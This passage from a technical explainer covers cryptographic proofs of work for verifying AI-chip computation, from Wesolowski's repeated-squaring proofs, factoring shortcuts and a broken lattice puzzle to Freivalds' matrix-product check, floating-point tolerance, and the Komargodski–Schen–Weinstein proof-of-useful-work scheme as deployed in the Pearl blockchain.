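The check works because 2^T = qℓ + r, so π^ℓ · x^r = x^(qℓ + r) = x^(2^T). In the example, 2⁵ = 32 = 4 × 7 + 4, so with the prime 7 the quotient and remainder are both 4. The proof is π = 5⁴ = 9 mod 77. The verifier computes 9⁷ = 37 mod 77 and 5⁴ = 9 mod 77, then multiplies them to get 333 = 25 mod 77, as required.

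With a 128-bit prime, the check takes a few hundred multiplications modulo N, whether T is a million or a trillion. The prover has to do extra work to find π but can split that work among several processors.

The prover must commit to y before it learns the prime. Otherwise it could choose any π and compute a y to match. If it knew the prime would be 7, for example, it could pick π = 2, compute 2⁷ · 5⁴ = 74 mod 77, and send y = 74. The verifier would accept this false answer even though the prover had done none of the squaring. When no verifier is present to choose the prime, the prover derives it by hashing x, y and T, so that any change to y changes the prime.

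Committing to y first leaves one harmless loophole. A prover that knows the right y can also get −y accepted by sending −π, because an odd power preserves the minus sign. Implementations therefore treat y and −y as the same answer.

For an inspector of AI chips, the main drawback of a chain of squarings is that it keeps only a tiny part of a GPU busy, so the answer shows that time has passed but almost nothing about how much computing took place. A chain could still be useful at a site with no live connection to the verifier. The site could derive each new challenge from the chain's latest value, which would limit how far ahead the operator could work. But an operator with squaring hardware twenty times faster than the verifier assumed could learn a day's challenges in little more than an hour.

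### Skipping the work by factoring N

Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip nearly all of the squaring. For example, 77 = 7 × 11, and the smallest number divisible by both 7 − 1 and 11 − 1 is 30, so the powers of 5 modulo 77 repeat every 30 multiplications. This means 5³² equals 5² modulo 77, which is 25. For a 2,048-bit N, someone who knows the factors needs only about three thousand multiplications, however large T is.

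In a test between two parties, the verifier can choose the primes, keep them secret, and check answers with the shortcut, so it needs no proof from the prover. A public audit requires an N whose factors nobody knows, because a verifier with the shortcut could fabricate answers. Several parties can generate such a number jointly, or they can use class groups, a different mathematical setting where repeated squaring works without secret factors.

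N must also be too large for the prover to factor, and in 2026 AI agents helped raise the minimum size. The public record for the RSA challenge numbers, which test how hard factoring is, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of its AI agent, Devin. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the company's AI, Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing software to GPUs. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

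This kind of prover has plenty of GPUs. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. With ten thousand GPUs, the prover could do that in about 33 days and then skip the squaring in every later test that used the same N. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's agents have since found a more efficient way to factor numbers of this size. A 2,048-bit number looked safe by comparison, because by the website's formula it would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or a hundred million years on the same ten thousand GPUs.

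That estimate assumes that nobody finds a fundamentally better method, which came into serious doubt in early December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies in advising operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

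The statement does not name the affected systems, but Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people in a post to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials saw no immediate threat. If the weakness does make factoring easier, a longer N may not be enough to keep repeated squaring secure. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings. This is sensible for protecting the internet but awkward for an inspector, because both companies train AI models on large numbers of chips and might one day be the provers.

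Puzzles built only on hash functions look safer. Anthropic says the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, one of which, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, depends entirely on hash functions. Proofs of sequential work can also be built from hash functions, using a committed graph and random checks much like Blocki and Smearsoll's.

### A sequential puzzle that failed

Quantum computers would break repeated squaring because they could factor N efficiently. In August 2023, Russell Lai and Giulio Malavolta presented a replacement based on lattices, the mathematical structures behind most post-quantum cryptography. By February 2024, Peikert and Tang had broken the assumption its security proof relied on.

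The proposal replaces squaring with a different repeated step. The prover writes a list of numbers as a binary string, multiplies it by a fixed random matrix, reduces the result modulo q, and flips the signs. This gives the list for the next step. After T steps, the prover has T binary strings that together satisfy a large system of linear equations.

Linear equations are usually easy to solve in parallel, but requiring the solution to contain only small numbers makes this difficult. An honest prover's solution consists of zeros and ones, but the verifier has to accept much larger numbers because the proof shortens the solution by repeatedly folding it in half, and the numbers grow with every fold. Lai and Malavolta assumed that finding any solution within this looser limit would still take about T sequential steps.

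Peikert and Tang split the system into two halves, work on both at the same time, and combine the results. They split each half again in the same way. The numbers in the solution grow with every level of splitting but stay within the limit. A chain of a billion steps has only about 30 levels, so an attacker with enough processors needs a number of rounds that grows with log T instead of T. An operator with thousands of GPUs has the kind of hardware this attack needs.

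The attack breaks a version of Lai and Malavolta's proof that differs from the original only in one arbitrary choice and has essentially the same security proof. It does not break the original as written, but Peikert and Tang conclude that whatever security the original has is fragile. They leave open a narrower assumption, that finding a solution as small as the honest one takes about T steps, but nobody yet has a fast way to prove possession of such a solution.

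Other lattice assumptions have weakened since then. In November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed a new quantum attack that Anthropic had found on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs far too much computation to threaten current standards, but that security would grow more slowly than expected if designers scaled those standards up in certain ways. The group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. A verifier could likewise require answers to two unrelated puzzles and agree in advance on how to retire either one.

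None of these puzzles needs the tensor cores. To test those, the verifier has to set matrix multiplication.

| Puzzle | Resource tested | Cost of checking | Hardware with an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search with SHA-256 | Hashing speed | One hash per solution | Mining chips, by a factor of thousands per joule |
| Search with scrypt or Argon2 | Memory and time combined | One full run of the function per solution | Machines with large, fast memory; custom chips if each attempt needs little memory |
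| Labelled graph with a Merkle tree | Memory and time combined | Tens of thousands of hashes for a million labels | Machines with large, fast memory |
| Equihash, Zcash's version | Memory and its bandwidth | 512 hashes per solution | Custom chips, by a factor of about ten per joule in 2018 |
| Repeated squaring with Wesolowski's proof | Time on one fast processor | A few hundred multiplications | Custom squaring circuits, by a factor of about twenty in 2019; any machine, if the operator can factor N |

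## Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Matrix multiplication is the natural test for an AI chip, because it is most of what the chip does in normal use and a verifier can check the result with little computation. It also reduces the problem of specialised hardware, because the chip's tensor cores are already specialised. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) puts their advantage over a GPU's general-purpose cores at ten times or more for some calculations. An operator may have a newer chip that is two or three times as fast as the one under test, but is unlikely to have one that is thousands of times better, as mining machines are at hashing.

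The product C = AB of two n × n matrices has n² entries. The chip computes the entry in row i and column j by multiplying each number in row i of A by the matching number in column j of B and adding the results. Each entry takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so the whole product takes about 2n³ operations.

### Freivalds' check

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to test whether C is correct. The verifier picks a random vector r, a single column of n numbers. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is correct, the two agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r. The check requires only three matrix-vector multiplications, each taking about 2n² operations.

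Suppose C is wrong, and let D = AB − C. At least one entry of D is not zero. Call it d, in row i and column j. The wrong C passes only if Dr is zero everywhere, and in row i this means

d × rⱼ + (the other entries of row i times the other entries of r) = 0.

If rⱼ is chosen last, the part in brackets is already fixed, and only one value of rⱼ can make the total zero. If the verifier sets each entry of r to 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, rⱼ takes that value with probability at most 1/2. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

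For example, take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the prover returns a matrix C whose last entry is 51. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94), so the verifier detects the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), and the wrong product passes. The check catches this error only when the second entry of r is 1, which is true of two of the four possible vectors.

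Each round is more likely to catch a wrong product if the entries of r come from a larger set. If the verifier calculates modulo a prime p and picks each entry at random from all p values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses three such vectors, which brings the chance of accepting a wrong product below 2⁻¹⁸².

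At a realistic size of n = 32,768, the product takes about 7 × 10¹³ operations, or 0.07 seconds on a chip running at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Five rounds of checking take 30n² operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is about 2,200 times fewer.

The check saves less time than the operation count suggests. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, timed ten rounds at this size on an H100. Based on the number of operations, they should take 0.09% as long as the product, but they took 0.48% in 32-bit arithmetic and 2.69% in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. Memory speed limits the check because it reads whole matrices but does little arithmetic with each number. At n = 1,024, in 32-bit arithmetic, the check took nearly twice as long as the product, so a verifier should choose large matrices. Even with large matrices, checking every BF16 product from ten thousand busy H100s would occupy about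 270 more, so the verifier would probably check a random sample instead.

The check saves nothing when B is a single vector, as it often is when a language model writes text for one user. *Maverick* (2026) addresses that case with calculations done in advance. A verifier that sets its own puzzles can avoid the case.

A verifier who only wants to measure effort needs very few rounds. After five rounds with zeros and ones, a product with a single wrong entry can still pass one time in 32, but such an error lets the prover skip only about 65,000 of its 7 × 10¹³ operations. A prover that skips 1% of the rows and fills them with guesses gets 328 rows wrong. If the errors in those rows are linearly independent, as they almost certainly would be for unrelated guesses, one random vector misses them all with probability at most 2⁻³²⁸.

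### Choosing the vector last

The check works only if the prover doesn't know r when it settles on C. If it knows r, and r starts with a 1, it can calculate A(Br), put the result in the first column of C, and fill the rest with zeros. Cr then equals A(Br), and the prover passes without multiplying A by B. Nobody knows an equally fast check that needs no randomness, according to *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018), so the verifier can't avoid the problem by using a fixed test.

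Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, tried a similar attack on a real GPU. They altered a product by half its size in a way that a check using a known vector did not detect. Comparing the outputs of several GPUs did not help, because an attacker could make the same alteration to all four copies.

To prevent this, the prover commits to C by sending its hash before the verifier reveals r. When no verifier is present, the prover can derive r from the hash of C, much as it derives the prime in Wesolowski's proof. But it can then privately try different versions of C until one passes. With five rounds of zeros and ones, a prover with one wrong entry would need only about 32 attempts, so this variant needs a far smaller chance of accepting a wrong product.

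### Rounding

The proof above assumes exact arithmetic, but AI chips mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep only a few significant digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which rounds to −65,504 in FP16, so the total is 0.

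Different chips add in different orders. For FP16, tensor cores in NVIDIA's A100 generation add products in groups of eight, and those in the H100 generation add them in groups of sixteen. The result also depends on the kernel, the program that carries out the multiplication on the GPU. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) traces small differences between mathematically identical products to software that chooses its kernel based on batch size. These differences are not random in the usual sense, since the experiments in *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* gave identical bits in nearly all cases when the settings stayed the same.

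A correctly computed C can therefore fail an exact comparison, so the verifier must allow some tolerance. Alpay and Başaran divide the largest difference between A(Br) and Cr by the largest entry of Cr. For correct products, this ratio was about 0.02% in FP16 and 0.16% in BF16. They set the tolerance at three times the largest ratio they saw from correct products. When they flipped one bit in an FP16 product, the ratio rose to 0.2%, more than three times the tolerance.

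The check misses errors within its tolerance. In Veit's tests, it never found an entry that was off by half the threshold and always found one that was off by 1.5 times the threshold. Alpay and Başaran estimate that a prover who doesn't know r can hide an error of about 0.1% of the output in FP16 and 0.5% in FP8, an 8-bit format.

This slack matters less than it seems for measuring effort. Suppose the entries of A and B are random with an average of zero, and the prover leaves out a share f of the terms in every sum. Each entry of C is then off by about √f times its typical size. To keep the error within 0.5%, the prover has to keep f below 1 in 40,000, which is less than one term in a sum of 32,768.

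A prover could gain more by switching to a lower-precision number format. On Alpay and Başaran's card, FP8 ran almost twice as fast as BF16, and correct products in the two formats left nearly the same differences. If the verifier's numbers fit into FP8, the verifier can't tell from the check which format the chip used. The verifier can prevent this by using numbers that need BF16's full precision, because rounding them to FP8 would put the product off by several percent.

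### Getting exact answers

Integer arithmetic avoids rounding. Tensor cores in many GPUs can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, shows that the sum is exact in any order if it has at most 131,071 terms, so n = 32,768 is well within the limit. Chen compared two kernels on all 448 linear layers of two language models, and their results differed only in the later step that scales and rounds the sums. A puzzle can omit that step and require the raw sums, which Freivalds' check can then test with no error tolerance.

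Using integers makes a model's predictions worse when the product comes from a real model. *Sable* (2026) converts a language model with 32 billion parameters to integer arithmetic so that a proof system can check every bit. The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. This loss doesn't matter for a puzzle made of random numbers, which makes no predictions. But an integer puzzle suits only chips with fast integer units, and NVIDIA cut the integer speed of its Blackwell Ultra chips to a small fraction of their floating-point speed.

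The alternative is to reproduce the rounding. Badash and colleagues worked out how tensor cores in three generations of NVIDIA GPUs add and round, and wrote a simulator that runs on ordinary processors. It matched the hardware bit for bit on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The simulator is slow, so a verifier could use it to recompute only a few random entries exactly, and run Freivalds' check with a tolerance on the whole product. Theorists are also adapting proof systems to rounded numbers, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

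A failed check still doesn't prove cheating, because the chip may be faulty. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large data centres in which about one processor core in a thousand silently returned wrong results, so a verifier should repeat the test before accusing anyone. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) describes how to locate and repair the wrong entries in half-precision GPU products, which could help to tell a faulty chip from skipped work.

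### Sending less than the whole matrix

At n = 32,768, C has about a billion entries and takes up 4.3 gigabytes in 32-bit integers. A chip that finishes a product every 0.07 seconds would have to transmit 61 gigabytes per second to send each one to a checker. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which a protected part of a computer's main processor checks a GPU's work on a language model. With long prompts, moving intermediate results between the processor and the GPU became one of the main delays, even though both were in the same computer.

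A prover that sends only Cr might not have C, because it can compute Cr as A(Br). The prover can instead commit to the rows of C with a Merkle tree, as Blocki and Smearsoll's prover does with its labels, and then send only the rows that the verifier picks at random. Once it has the rows, the verifier picks r, computes Br once, and checks that row i of C times r equals row i of A times Br for each row i it received.

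If 10% of the rows are wrong, a random sample of 44 rows includes at least one of them 99% of the time. Those 44 rows take up less than six megabytes. If only 1% are wrong, the check needs 460 rows, the same number as for wrong labels, which take up about 60 megabytes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies the same idea to whole language models, points out that such methods can miss invalid work in the parts of the committed data that nobody checks. This is acceptable for measuring effort, since a few unchecked wrong rows save the prover little work.

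### Correct products that take little work

Freivalds' check establishes that C is the product of A and B, but not that anyone spent 2n³ operations computing it. If the operator chooses the matrices, it can fill A with zeros and know the product immediately. It can also use a matrix with hidden structure. For example, if A is itself the product of a 32,768 × 100 matrix and a 100 × 32,768 matrix, the operator can multiply B by these two thin matrices in turn, with about 160 times fewer operations. And if the same A and B come up twice, the operator can return a stored answer.

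Another shortcut, which Volker Strassen found in 1969, works for any matrices. It splits each matrix into four blocks and uses seven block multiplications instead of the usual eight. Each block multiplication can be done the same way, and every level saves an eighth of the remaining multiplications, so two levels save 23% in total and three save 33%. Later methods need even fewer operations in theory, but Komargodski and colleagues consider them unlikely to be practical on any imaginable hardware.

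One level of Strassen's method saves an eighth of the multiplication work but requires 18 extra additions of whole blocks. At n = 32,768 in BF16, each addition reads two blocks of about half a gigabyte and writes a third, so together they move 29 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 8.7 milliseconds to move that much data, and the method saves only 8.8 milliseconds of the 70-millisecond product, so a simple version would gain almost nothing. A state with good programmers could combine the additions with the multiplications and keep part of the gain, which would leave several percent of each chip's capacity unaccounted for.

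The choice of numbers can make Strassen's method harder to exploit. Each of its seven multiplications involves a sum or difference of blocks. If the entries cover the full 8-bit range from −128 to 127, these sums need nine bits and no longer fit the tensor cores' 8-bit inputs. The prover would have to use a wider format, which typically runs at half the speed, and would lose far more than the eighth that the method saves. In floating point, rounding complicates the check but also helps detect Strassen's method, which rounds differently from the standard one. A verifier that specifies the order of addition and recomputes some entries exactly would notice the difference.

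### Matrices from a fresh challenge

A prover who chooses the matrices can save work by using zeros, hidden structure or stored answers. To prevent this, the verifier sends a short random seed, and both sides expand it into A and B with a hash function. The prover can't have seen these matrices before, and almost all random matrices lack any structure that would help. Komargodski and colleagues argue that a prover who could still do much less work would have found a much faster way to multiply random matrices, which would be a major breakthrough in algorithms. As with the hash puzzle, someone could have made such a breakthrough in secret, and the argument does not rule out small savings such as Strassen's.

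Both sides also have to agree on how to expand the seed. Komargodski and colleagues mention two recent constructions of matrices that look random but that anyone with a secret key can multiply almost as fast as they can read them. A prover that chose how to expand the seed could build in such a key and skip nearly all the work. There is no obvious way to hide a key like this in a standard hash function.

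One seed can start a long series of products. The prover derives each new pair of matrices from the Merkle root of the previous product, so it can't prepare later pairs in advance. Ten minutes of work at full speed gives about 8,500 products, whose roots take up less than 300 kilobytes. The verifier receives the list of roots, picks some products at random, and asks for rows from them. The prover may have to recompute those products, because storing all 8,500 would take 37 terabytes. The amount of work doesn't depend on chance, so a chip that uses only 80% of its capacity for the task returns a list that is a fifth too short.

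A verifier may still prefer a lottery like the hash puzzle, in which the prover reports only its winning products. The prover combines the seed with a counter to get each pair of matrices, hashes their product C, and wins if the hash falls below a target. Komargodski and colleagues describe such a puzzle as a first step towards their aim of adding noise to matrices that a user wants to multiply anyway. Monfared and colleagues ran matrix lotteries on an H100. If one product in ten wins, the verifier has only a tenth as many to check, but the number of wins again depends on luck. The test for 80% effort therefore needs about 243 wins, as before, which take a chip nearly three minutes at 14 products per second.

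A lottery also gives the prover a reason to introduce small errors. In floating point, a prover can change the last digit of one entry, stay within the tolerance, and get a new hash. It could multiply one pair of matrices and then try millions of slightly different versions of C until one wins. Exact integer arithmetic prevents this, because only one C is correct. But the verifier then has to check the whole matrix, since a sample of rows would probably miss the one entry the prover changed.

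## Drawing the proof from work that someone wants done

A chip that multiplies random matrices all day passes every test described so far but earns its owner nothing. Dwork and Naor noted the same drawback in their e-mail puzzles in 1992, writing that evaluating the function "serves no useful purpose" except as a deterrent, and that a scheme in which the effort had some other use would be exciting. Cryptographers now call such a scheme a proof of useful work. If the matrix products of ordinary AI work could also serve as proofs, an operator could account for its chips at all times without taking them out of service.

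Komargodski and colleagues require such a scheme to produce results that someone is willing to pay for. They also require that the honest prover do hardly more work than the task itself requires, and that nobody can pass the check with much less work than the honest prover does.

Drawing the proof from useful work is hard because the operator has to choose the inputs. In the matrix puzzles above, the verifier's seed determined the matrices, which ruled out zeros, hidden structure and stored answers. A useful multiplication needs the operator's own matrices, and the operator can pick ones that are easy to multiply. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in 2019 that a proof of useful work was "probably not feasible". Ethereum later gave up proof of work.

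### A hash puzzle on the side

The simplest attempt is to do the useful task and solve a hash puzzle alongside it. Suppose the task takes t steps and the puzzle takes c times as many. An honest prover does (1 + c)t steps, while a cheat who solves only the puzzle does ct steps.

With c = 0.1, the honest prover does only 10% more work than the task requires, but a cheat who skips the task gets the same proofs with an eleventh of the honest prover's work. Raising c to 10 cuts the cheat's saving to 9%, but the honest prover then does eleven times the work of the task. No value of c keeps both the honest prover's extra work and the cheat's saving small, so the proof has to come from the task itself.

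In 2017 Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Vasudevan gave what Komargodski and colleagues believe was the first formal treatment of proofs drawn from useful work. Their prover could choose the problem, but to convince the verifier that it had solved it, it had to solve many related problems, and more of them for larger problems. An owner with a useful problem would do better to solve it once and run a separate puzzle for the proof. According to Komargodski and colleagues, the next version of the paper withdrew all claims of usefulness.

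### Noise that is cheap to remove

The scheme that Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein published in 2025 disguises the matrices before multiplying them. A simpler version, which does not work, explains the design. The prover hashes the challenge σ together with its matrices A and B, and expands the hash into two random n × n matrices, E and F. It then computes

C′ = (A + E)(B + F).

The arithmetic is exact and uses a finite number system, such as the integers modulo a prime, so A + E and B + F are completely random whatever A and B contain. A prover that starts with zeros therefore has just as much work to do. The hash has to cover A and B as well as σ, because a prover that knew E before choosing A could set A = −E and multiply by zero.

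However, the owner wants AB, and C′ equals AB + AF + E(B + F). Removing the noise takes two more full products, AF and E(B + F), so the honest prover computes three products in total. Someone who only wants the proof can compute one and discard the result.

Komargodski and colleagues give the noise low rank so that removing it takes little computation. They build E by multiplying an n × r matrix E₁ by an r × n matrix E₂, with r much smaller than n, and build F from F₁ and F₂ in the same way. To compute AF, the prover multiplies A by F₁ and the result by F₂, which avoids multiplying two full matrices.

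For example, the matrices from the previous section, A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], have the product [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. With r = 1, E could be the column (1, 2) times the row (1, 0), which is [[1, 0], [2, 0]]. F could be the column (1, 0) times the row (1, 1), which is [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. The disguised matrices are A + E = [[2, 2], [5, 4]] and B + F = [[6, 7], [7, 8]], and their product is [[26, 30], [58, 67]]. Subtracting AF = [[1, 1], [3, 3]] and E(B + F) = [[6, 7], [12, 14]] from it gives AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

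### Hashing the steps instead of the result

With low-rank noise, a prover can again save work by choosing easy inputs. If A and B are all zeros, then C′ is EF, which the prover can compute as E₁(E₂F₁)F₂. The part in brackets is an r × r matrix, so the whole calculation takes about 2n²r operations instead of 2n³. With n = 32,768 and r = 128, that is 1/256 of the work an honest prover does. Freivalds' check would not catch this, because EF is the correct product.

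Komargodski and colleagues therefore take the proof from the steps of the multiplication. The prover cuts both disguised matrices into blocks of r × r numbers. Each block of C′ starts at zero, and the prover adds the products of n/r pairs of blocks to it one at a time, hashing the running total after each addition. In the small example, where each block is a single number, the top left entry goes from 0 to 2 × 6 = 12 and then to 12 + 2 × 7 = 26, so the prover hashes 12 and 26.

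This defeats the all-zero trick because even when A and B are zero, each addition requires multiplying two r × r blocks of noise. Such a block of E is the product of r rows of E₁ and r columns of E₂, and by itself it is close to a uniformly random matrix, even though E as a whole has low rank.

The full procedure is:

1. The prover hashes σ, A and B, and expands the hash into E₁, E₂, F₁ and F₂.
2. It computes E and F and adds them to A and B.
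3. It multiplies A + E by B + F in blocks and hashes the running totals.
4. If a hash falls below the target, the prover has a valid proof.
5. It subtracts AF + E(B + F) from the result and keeps AB.

With n = 32,768 and r = 128, there are 256³, or about 16.8 million, running totals. Storing them all would take 1.1 terabytes, so Komargodski and colleagues suggest hashing each one separately, as its own lottery ticket. A chip that completes 14 products per second draws about 235 million tickets per second, so the verifier can set the difficulty to let the chip win often enough to average out luck.

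The versions compare as follows at this size, with work measured in full matrix products:

| Scheme | Work of the honest prover | Work of a cheat who only wants the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Task plus a hash puzzle a tenth as long | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Full-rank noise, hash of the result | 3 | 1 |
| Low-rank noise, hash of the result | 1.02 | 0.004 |
| Low-rank noise, hashes of the running totals | 1.02 | about 1.01, if no shortcut exists |

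A verifier can check one winning ticket without repeating the whole matrix product. If the prover has committed to A and B with Merkle trees, it reveals the 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B that went into the winning block. The verifier derives the noise and recomputes the block, which takes a few billion operations instead of 7 × 10¹³.

The rows and columns for one win take up about 8.4 megabytes with 8-bit numbers, so the 243 wins needed to tell full effort from 80% would come to two gigabytes per chip. The rows and columns would also reveal parts of the operator's model and its users' data, a problem random puzzles avoid. Komargodski and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince the verifier that the ticket is valid without showing the matrices. Such proofs take a lot of computing to produce, which hardly matters in a blockchain, where wins are rare, but would matter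 in an inspection that needs hundreds of wins from each chip.

### What the noise costs

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a thin n × r matrix takes about 2n²r operations, which is r/n of a full product. Building E and F takes two multiplications of this size and removing the noise takes four, so the overhead in operations is about 6r/n. With r = 128, the overhead is nearly 19% for n = 4,096 and 2.3% for n = 32,768.

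Komargodski and colleagues timed the scheme with r = 64 on five layers from two large language models. By operation count, the overhead should have been between 2% and 4%, but the scheme took between 7.8% and 34.3% longer than NVIDIA's standard library for matrix multiplication. In the worst case, the library took 5.44 milliseconds and the full scheme took 7.31. The multiplication accounted for 5.53 of those 7.31 milliseconds, so nearly all the extra time went into hashing the inputs and adding and removing noise. Memory speed probably limits these steps, as it does Freivalds' check.

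The scheme was faster than the multiplication routine of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, on two of the five layers, including by 32% on the largest. This gain reflects the slowness of vLLM's routine more than the effect of the noise, since an operator could switch to the faster library without producing proofs.

An operator under inspection incurs an overhead of 8% to 34% on every hour of work. Spot checks with random puzzles that occupied each chip 5% of the time would have a lower overhead but would leave the other 95% of its time unexamined.

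A prover that doesn't need AB can skip the four multiplications that remove the noise. That saves 1.6% of the computation in a matrix product at n = 32,768 but 12.5% at n = 4,096, so small matrices leave noticeable capacity unaccounted for even if the scheme is otherwise secure.

### The conjecture behind it

Nobody has proved that computing the running totals takes as much work as the full multiplication. Each total on its own requires the product of two random-looking blocks, for which no great shortcut is known. But the prover builds the n² entries of E from only 2nr random numbers, so the blocks are related to one another. A cheat whose inputs are all zeros might be able to use these relations. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that working them out means solving systems of linear equations that are as hard as the multiplication.

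The paper examines one natural shortcut. When the inputs are zero, the running totals after a given number of additions form a matrix E₁TF₂, where T is a small r × r matrix. A cheater can find every T with relatively little computation. But expanding each T into its full matrix of totals takes about 2n²r operations, and there are n/r such matrices, so the work is again about 2n³ operations.

Any method must at least write down the n³/r numbers in the running totals, which sets a firm lower limit on the number of steps. With r = 128, this limit is only 1/256 of the honest prover's 2n³ operations. In theory, fast multiplication methods for non-square matrices come close to it, but Komargodski and colleagues consider these impractical too.

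The formal assumption also concerns only how the work grows with n. A method that halved the work at every size would be consistent with the assumption, but it would leave half of each chip's capacity free for undeclared work.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof of the conjecture or an attack on it. Researchers have been extending the scheme to floating-point numbers, where easy inputs are a threat again because a prover can choose entries so large that rounding erases the noise. Stronger noise prevents this but makes the result less accurate, since rounding errors remain after the subtraction.

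The September 2026 specification for Pearl, a blockchain that uses the scheme, addresses this with four numerical tests. They limit how many entries can drown out the noise, require a minimum of noise in every row, limit unusually large outputs, and require most terms in each sum to vary enough to affect it. *On Pearl Blockchain's Proof of Useful Work* (Ding, 2026) calls these tests ad hoc and says it is hard to judge whether they cover every attack.

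Ding instead proposes a single condition, that the product must change if any one entry of the noise is set to zero. The proposal also lets each prover choose its own balance between accuracy and the chance of passing. However, checking the condition takes at least as much computation as the product itself, and Ding does not prove that products meeting the condition are hard to compute.

Komargodski and colleagues also sketch a version in which the noise cancels out and doesn't have to be removed. The prover multiplies A by a random rotation R and B by the reverse rotation, so that (AR)(RᵀB) = AB. The running totals still look scrambled, because the rotations cancel only in the complete sum. This version might suit floating-point arithmetic better, but it fails when A and B are zero unless the prover first adds a random matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The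 version's security also rests on a subtler conjecture.

### The scheme in use

Pearl put the scheme into practice in spring 2026. It is a variant of Bitcoin in which miners earn a currency called PRL by multiplying matrices. Hashrate Index, a website about mining, dates the launch to April 27, while Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, puts it around March. In May, Together AI, a company that rents out AI computing, announced a partnership with Pearl's developers. Arora, Cases and colleagues (2026) write in the announcement, *Together AI and Pearl Research Labs Team Up*, that the protocol harnesses "the computation of inference and training workloads". Inference means running a trained model.

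Basu tried to measure how much of the mining was useful and concluded that none of it was. Basu estimated from the network's total speed that it had the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090 graphics cards and, assuming 350 watts per card, drew 112 megawatts. The actual number of machines is unknown.

Pearl's verification program checks that the matrices' entries lie between −64 and 64, that the Merkle proofs are consistent, that the winning block is correct, and that its hash meets the target. It does not check where the matrices came from, and Pearl's example program for miners fills them with random numbers.

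Basu tested this by writing a mining program that used only random matrices. A mining pool, which combines the efforts of many miners and splits the rewards, accepted 44 of the program's answers, three from an NVIDIA RTX 3090 and 41 from an AMD MI300X. In a separate run of about eight hours, the most widely used mining program had 10,683 answers accepted and earned 1.2477 PRL.

To find out what other miners were doing, Basu examined that program and collected data on 8,012 machines in one pool. All the machines appeared able to run AI models. The program contained thousands of text strings related to matrix multiplication and mining, but none of the names from common AI software that Basu searched for. It used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little for most language models.

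A filter for random matrices would be easy to evade. In uniformly random matrices, 22% of entries had an absolute value above 50, compared with 0.8% in simulated model weights. When Basu drew the random numbers from a bell curve instead, the share fell to 0.5%. A more careful test might distinguish these matrices from real weights, but a miner could adapt to that test too.

The evidence that Pearl accepts random matrices is strong and consistent with the protocol's design, but the claim that the whole network does nothing useful is weaker. Programmers can remove or disguise text strings, and a small model could fit in the memory that Basu observed. The pool held about 21% of the network's computing power, and Basu sampled only the machines of its 15 largest miners. Basu says that Together AI's inference runs separately from the mining, but gives no measurements of the company's machines.

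The financial figures are less reliable still. The paper gives the return from mining on an RTX 3090 as −1% in one place and −72% in another, because it uses a price of 76 cents per PRL for some calculations and 21 cents for others. It also gives 38% as the increase in the rental price of cheap GPUs both since Pearl's launch and in the two weeks after the main mining program came out. These errors affect the estimates of cost and profit but not the 44 accepted answers.

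### Why miners choose random matrices

Komargodski and colleagues designed the scheme so that matrices of zeros are as hard to multiply as any others, and they rely on economic incentives to make miners choose matrices that somebody will pay for. They never promised that the work would be useful. Basu acknowledges this and directs most of the criticism at Pearl's marketing.

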